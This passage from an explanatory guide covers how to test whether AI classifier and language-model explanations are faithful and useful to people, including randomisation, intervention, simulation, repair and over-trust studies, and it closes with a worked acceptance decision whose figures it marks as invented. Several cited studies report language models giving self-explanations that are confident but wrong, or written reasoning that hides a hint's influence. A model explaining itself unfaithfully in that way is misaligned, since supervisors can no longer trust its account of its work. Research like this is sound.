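To check that the highlights depend on what the classifier learned, the assessor can make a copy of the classifier, replace the copy's learned weights with random numbers and run the explanation method on it. If the method still highlights "smell gas", it is probably responding to something about the words themselves, such as their rarity.

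In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A second language model then described each feature and used the description to pick out the words that activated it. In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained ones.

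Apparently, features of a random network are easy to describe because many of them respond to a single word. The trained models' features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, but the standard scores did not measure this. Heap and colleagues recommend also measuring how abstract the features are. They point out that a random network still computes something, so a description of it can be true without describing anything the model learned.

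The assessor can also randomise the explanation method. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of their autoencoders at or near random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The researchers also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. Three of the designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The natural language autoencoders described earlier have similar reconstruction scores, so they too may miss features despite those scores.

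Repeating a test on fresh text is an easier check. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) scored how well short descriptions fitted single weights. Lasting differences between weights accounted for about 85% to 90% of the variation in scores in weight-sparse models, but barely half in an ordinary pretrained model. In a single check, a few percent of the weights in ordinary models had seemed interpretable, but almost none passed when the researchers resampled the text.

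Passing these checks shows that an explanation depends on the trained model, but it may still describe that model wrongly.

### Intervention

Erasure tests whether the highlighted words matter at all. Intervention tests whether changing a part has the effect that the explanation predicts. The part can be a word score, a concept, a rule or a database query. The assessor should write down the expected effect before making the change, because it is easy to explain any result afterwards.

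Suppose the classifier's scores attribute 0.55 of the 0.95 probability to "gas". Replacing "gas" with "paint" should then lower the probability to about 0.40. If the result is 0.33, the error is 0.07. The assessor repeats this on a few hundred messages and compares the average error with the tolerance in the specification, much as Steerling-8B's agreement condition requires.

The average error also needs a baseline. The assessor can shuffle the scores among the words of each message and make the same predictions again. If the shuffled scores give equally good predictions, the real ones are uninformative. A baseline mattered when Korznikov and colleagues tested whether editing a feature changes one fact and leaves others alone. Their partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. Someone who had tested only the trained autoencoders might have taken 0.72 as evidence that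 they had found the model's own concepts.

Tests of generative systems need repeated runs, because the same prompt can produce different answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run can't show whether a model's explanation of itself is faithful, and notes that asking for an explanation can change the answer. If the label changes in nine runs out of ten with an edit, and in one out of ten without it, the edit probably affects the label.

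Intervention gives the best evidence of the three automatic tests, but only about the changes tested. The hint experiments on written reasoning have the same limit. An explanation may predict effects correctly but still be useless to a supervisor who can't understand it.

### Simulation

In a simulation test, people predict what the system will do. The assessor compares their accuracy with and without an explanation, since many outputs are easy to guess without one.

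In the Microsoft study *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly assigned to five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment, with its formula either shown or hidden. These four groups saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so any differences between them came from the presentation.

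People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, and those who saw the eight-fact formula were worst, behind even those who saw no formula. Seeing a formula therefore helped people guess the model's predictions only when the formula was short.

These were price formulas, but researchers have since run similar tests on language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict how GPT-4 would answer a related question. They then saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

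The gain is about 14 correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, though some of it may come from considering the same question twice. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but they sometimes misled people. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

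The choice of questions matters too. People were 82% accurate without an explanation when the new question only changed a word like "all" to "some", which left little room for an explanation to help. The housing association's specification has a similar flaw, because it requires supervisors to predict, nine times in ten, whether removing a word would change the label. Removing one word rarely changes a label, so a supervisor who always answered "no change" might pass. The assessor should choose the trials so that the label changes in half of them.

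Simulation is harder to test when the system writes text, because nobody can list every acceptable summary of an article. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) has people predict which pieces of information the output will contain. An explanation such as "the summary should include the key event" applies to many articles, but the reader must still work out which event the model will treat as key.

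### Repair

In a repair test, the assessor plants faults and checks whether people can find and fix them. One way is to train ten copies of the classifier on altered data, each with a different shortcut. In one copy's training data, for example, most of the urgent messages might end with "regards". Some supervisors get the display and a sample of messages, while others get only the messages and their labels. Each has 20 minutes to name the shortcut. An engineer then removes it and reruns the accuracy tests to see whether the repair broke anything else.

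This kind of test is rare. The programmers in Lango and Dušek's study did repair omissions, but the study had no comparison group. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because a word deliberately attached to one label probably stands out more than a slight bias against a style of writing.

The Microsoft study suggests that transparency can make it harder for people to notice a model's faults. The models added $350,000 to the price for each bathroom, so they greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. The result held in a second experiment, with 750 people and typical US prices.

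The effect did not appear in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated each price before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, except among those who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. The researchers think the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. This explanation fits all four experiments, though the warning might have helped for other reasons.

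The same study also gives a reason for transparency. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design the misleading apartment because they had read the formula and seen how much it added for a bathroom. A display that distracts someone making twelve quick decisions may still help engineers looking for faults. An assessor should therefore test each group of users on the work they will do.

### Over-trust in language models

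In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people spot a language model's wrong answers. They randomly assigned high-school graduates to five groups of 25. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems, and earned a bonus for correct judgements.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
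|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their results support this only weakly. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the one-sided argument added about four mistakes. Written reasoning improved people's judgments, since they accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. The study measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this share was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation. Showing both sides looks promising because it was the only explanation that clearly reduced the number of wrong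 answers accepted, but it needs a larger trial.

The study also found that people rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, but the model's own reasoning only 56.5% of the time. A different model had written the one-sided arguments after seeing the answers, so they could not have recorded how the first model reached those answers. An assessor who asked users which explanation helped them understand the system would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

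Agreeing with a model's verdict may also make people less careful when they check its reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning that contained planted errors. Those who agreed with the model's verdict trusted it more and found fewer of the errors, and omissions were the hardest to spot. This is a correlation, so careless readers may have been more inclined to agree.

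However, explanations don't always cause over-trust. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not make people rely more on wrong answers. Participants often used the evidence supplied with the answers to catch persuasive but misleading explanations. Palod and colleagues may have found otherwise because they deliberately chose problems that their participants could not check. If so, a display should give its users something to check the explanation against, such as the original message or the cited page.

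### Language models as judges

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models rate explanations instead. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.69 between a language model's ratings and people's ratings of explanations for models that work on tables of data. The researchers don't offer the language model's ratings as a substitute for people's. The eight qualities rated included faithfulness, but a person or language model that reads an explanation without experimenting on the model being explained can rate only how faithful the explanation looks.

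Language models are less reliable at predicting what people will do with an explanation. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised a weaker judge model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, but raised people's accuracy by two. The judge's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, on questions where random guesses would match half the time. A vendor who tested the explanations only on language models would have greatly overestimated how much they help people.

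The result can even reverse depending on the judge. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested models trained to explain their own unusual behaviour. Their explanations helped weak judge models predict that behaviour but made strong judges' predictions worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by contrast, found that models' explanations of themselves helped predict their behaviour, and helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answers. The two studies used different tasks, so both results may be right.

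Language model judges do better on narrow questions with a clear answer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) measured agreement between people and language models with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.86 for whether an explanation identified the right task, but 0.48 for whether a plan to test the explanation was sound. People also agreed with each other less about the plans.

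Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison between systems. Zaman and Srivastava found that their judge was 80% accurate at detecting whether written reasoning admits that a hint influenced the answer. Suppose a judge has that accuracy on both good and bad explanations, and that 10% of one system's explanations are bad and 20% of another's are. The judge would flag $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 26\%$ of the first system's explanations as bad and 32% of the second's. Both rates are too high, and the gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to six. An assessor can correct for this by having people label a few hundred of the same explanations, but simulation and repair still need the people who will use the system.

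### Deciding whether to accept a system

Suppose the assessor has tested the vendor's classifier. For the simulation test, 20 supervisors used the display and 20 others saw only the messages and labels. Each made ten predictions about whether a change to a message would change its label. All of these results are invented.

| Accuracy | Requirement | Result | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages caught | At least 440 of 500 | 462 | Pass |
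| Routine messages wrongly flagged | At most 60 of 500 | 41 | Pass |
| Urgent messages caught after the worst single-word deletion | At least 440 of 500 | 449 | Pass |
| Routine messages wrongly flagged after the worst single-word deletion | At most 60 of 500 | 52 | Pass |

| Interpretability | Requirement | Result | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | At least 0.20 above random words | 0.46 (random words 0.08) | Pass |
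| Sufficiency | At most 0.10 | 0.06 | Pass |
| Highlights unchanged with random weights | At most 30% | 12% | Pass |
| Average error in predicted effects | At most 0.10 | 0.08 (shuffled scores 0.27) | Pass |
| Supervisors' predictions correct | At least 90% | 71% (68% without the display) | **Fail** |
| Wrong labels that supervisors accept | No more than without the display | 31% (33% without) | Pass |
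| Planted shortcuts found | At least 7 of 10 | 8 (3 without the display) | Pass |

The accuracy table alone would justify buying the classifier. The interpretability table shows that the word scores are faithful but that supervisors can't use them to predict what the classifier will do. The display improved their predictions by only three points, which could easily be chance with 200 predictions per group.

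The assessor should next ask which predictions the supervisors got wrong. Suppose 43 of the 58 errors involved messages that described two dangers, such as "There's a smell of gas and water is coming through the ceiling." The display highlighted "gas" most strongly, so supervisors expected the label to change if that word were removed. But the description of the leaking water alone kept the message urgent. The supervisors had read the highlights correctly, but the display didn't show how far the message was above the threshold for "urgent".

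That is a fault in the display, and the vendor can probably fix it without retraining the classifier. If the errors had been spread across all kinds of messages, the assessor would have more reason to suspect that the classifier's behaviour is too complicated for word highlights to convey, and to ask for a different kind of model.

The vendor might fix the display by printing, for each highlighted word, the label the classifier would give without it. The supervisors would then score nearly 100% on the old test by reading the answers off the display. The retest should use changes that the display doesn't list, such as an extra sentence about a baby, and supervisors who haven't seen the classifier before.

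The assessor should ask who needs to make these predictions. A night supervisor needs to make them when deciding whether a doubtful message can wait until morning, so the association shouldn't rely on the display for that yet. An inspector who checks the system once a month needs to find shortcuts instead, and eight out of ten is a good start. The association could accept the display for the monthly inspection now, and have staff read every message the classifier marks as routine until a new version passes the simulation test.
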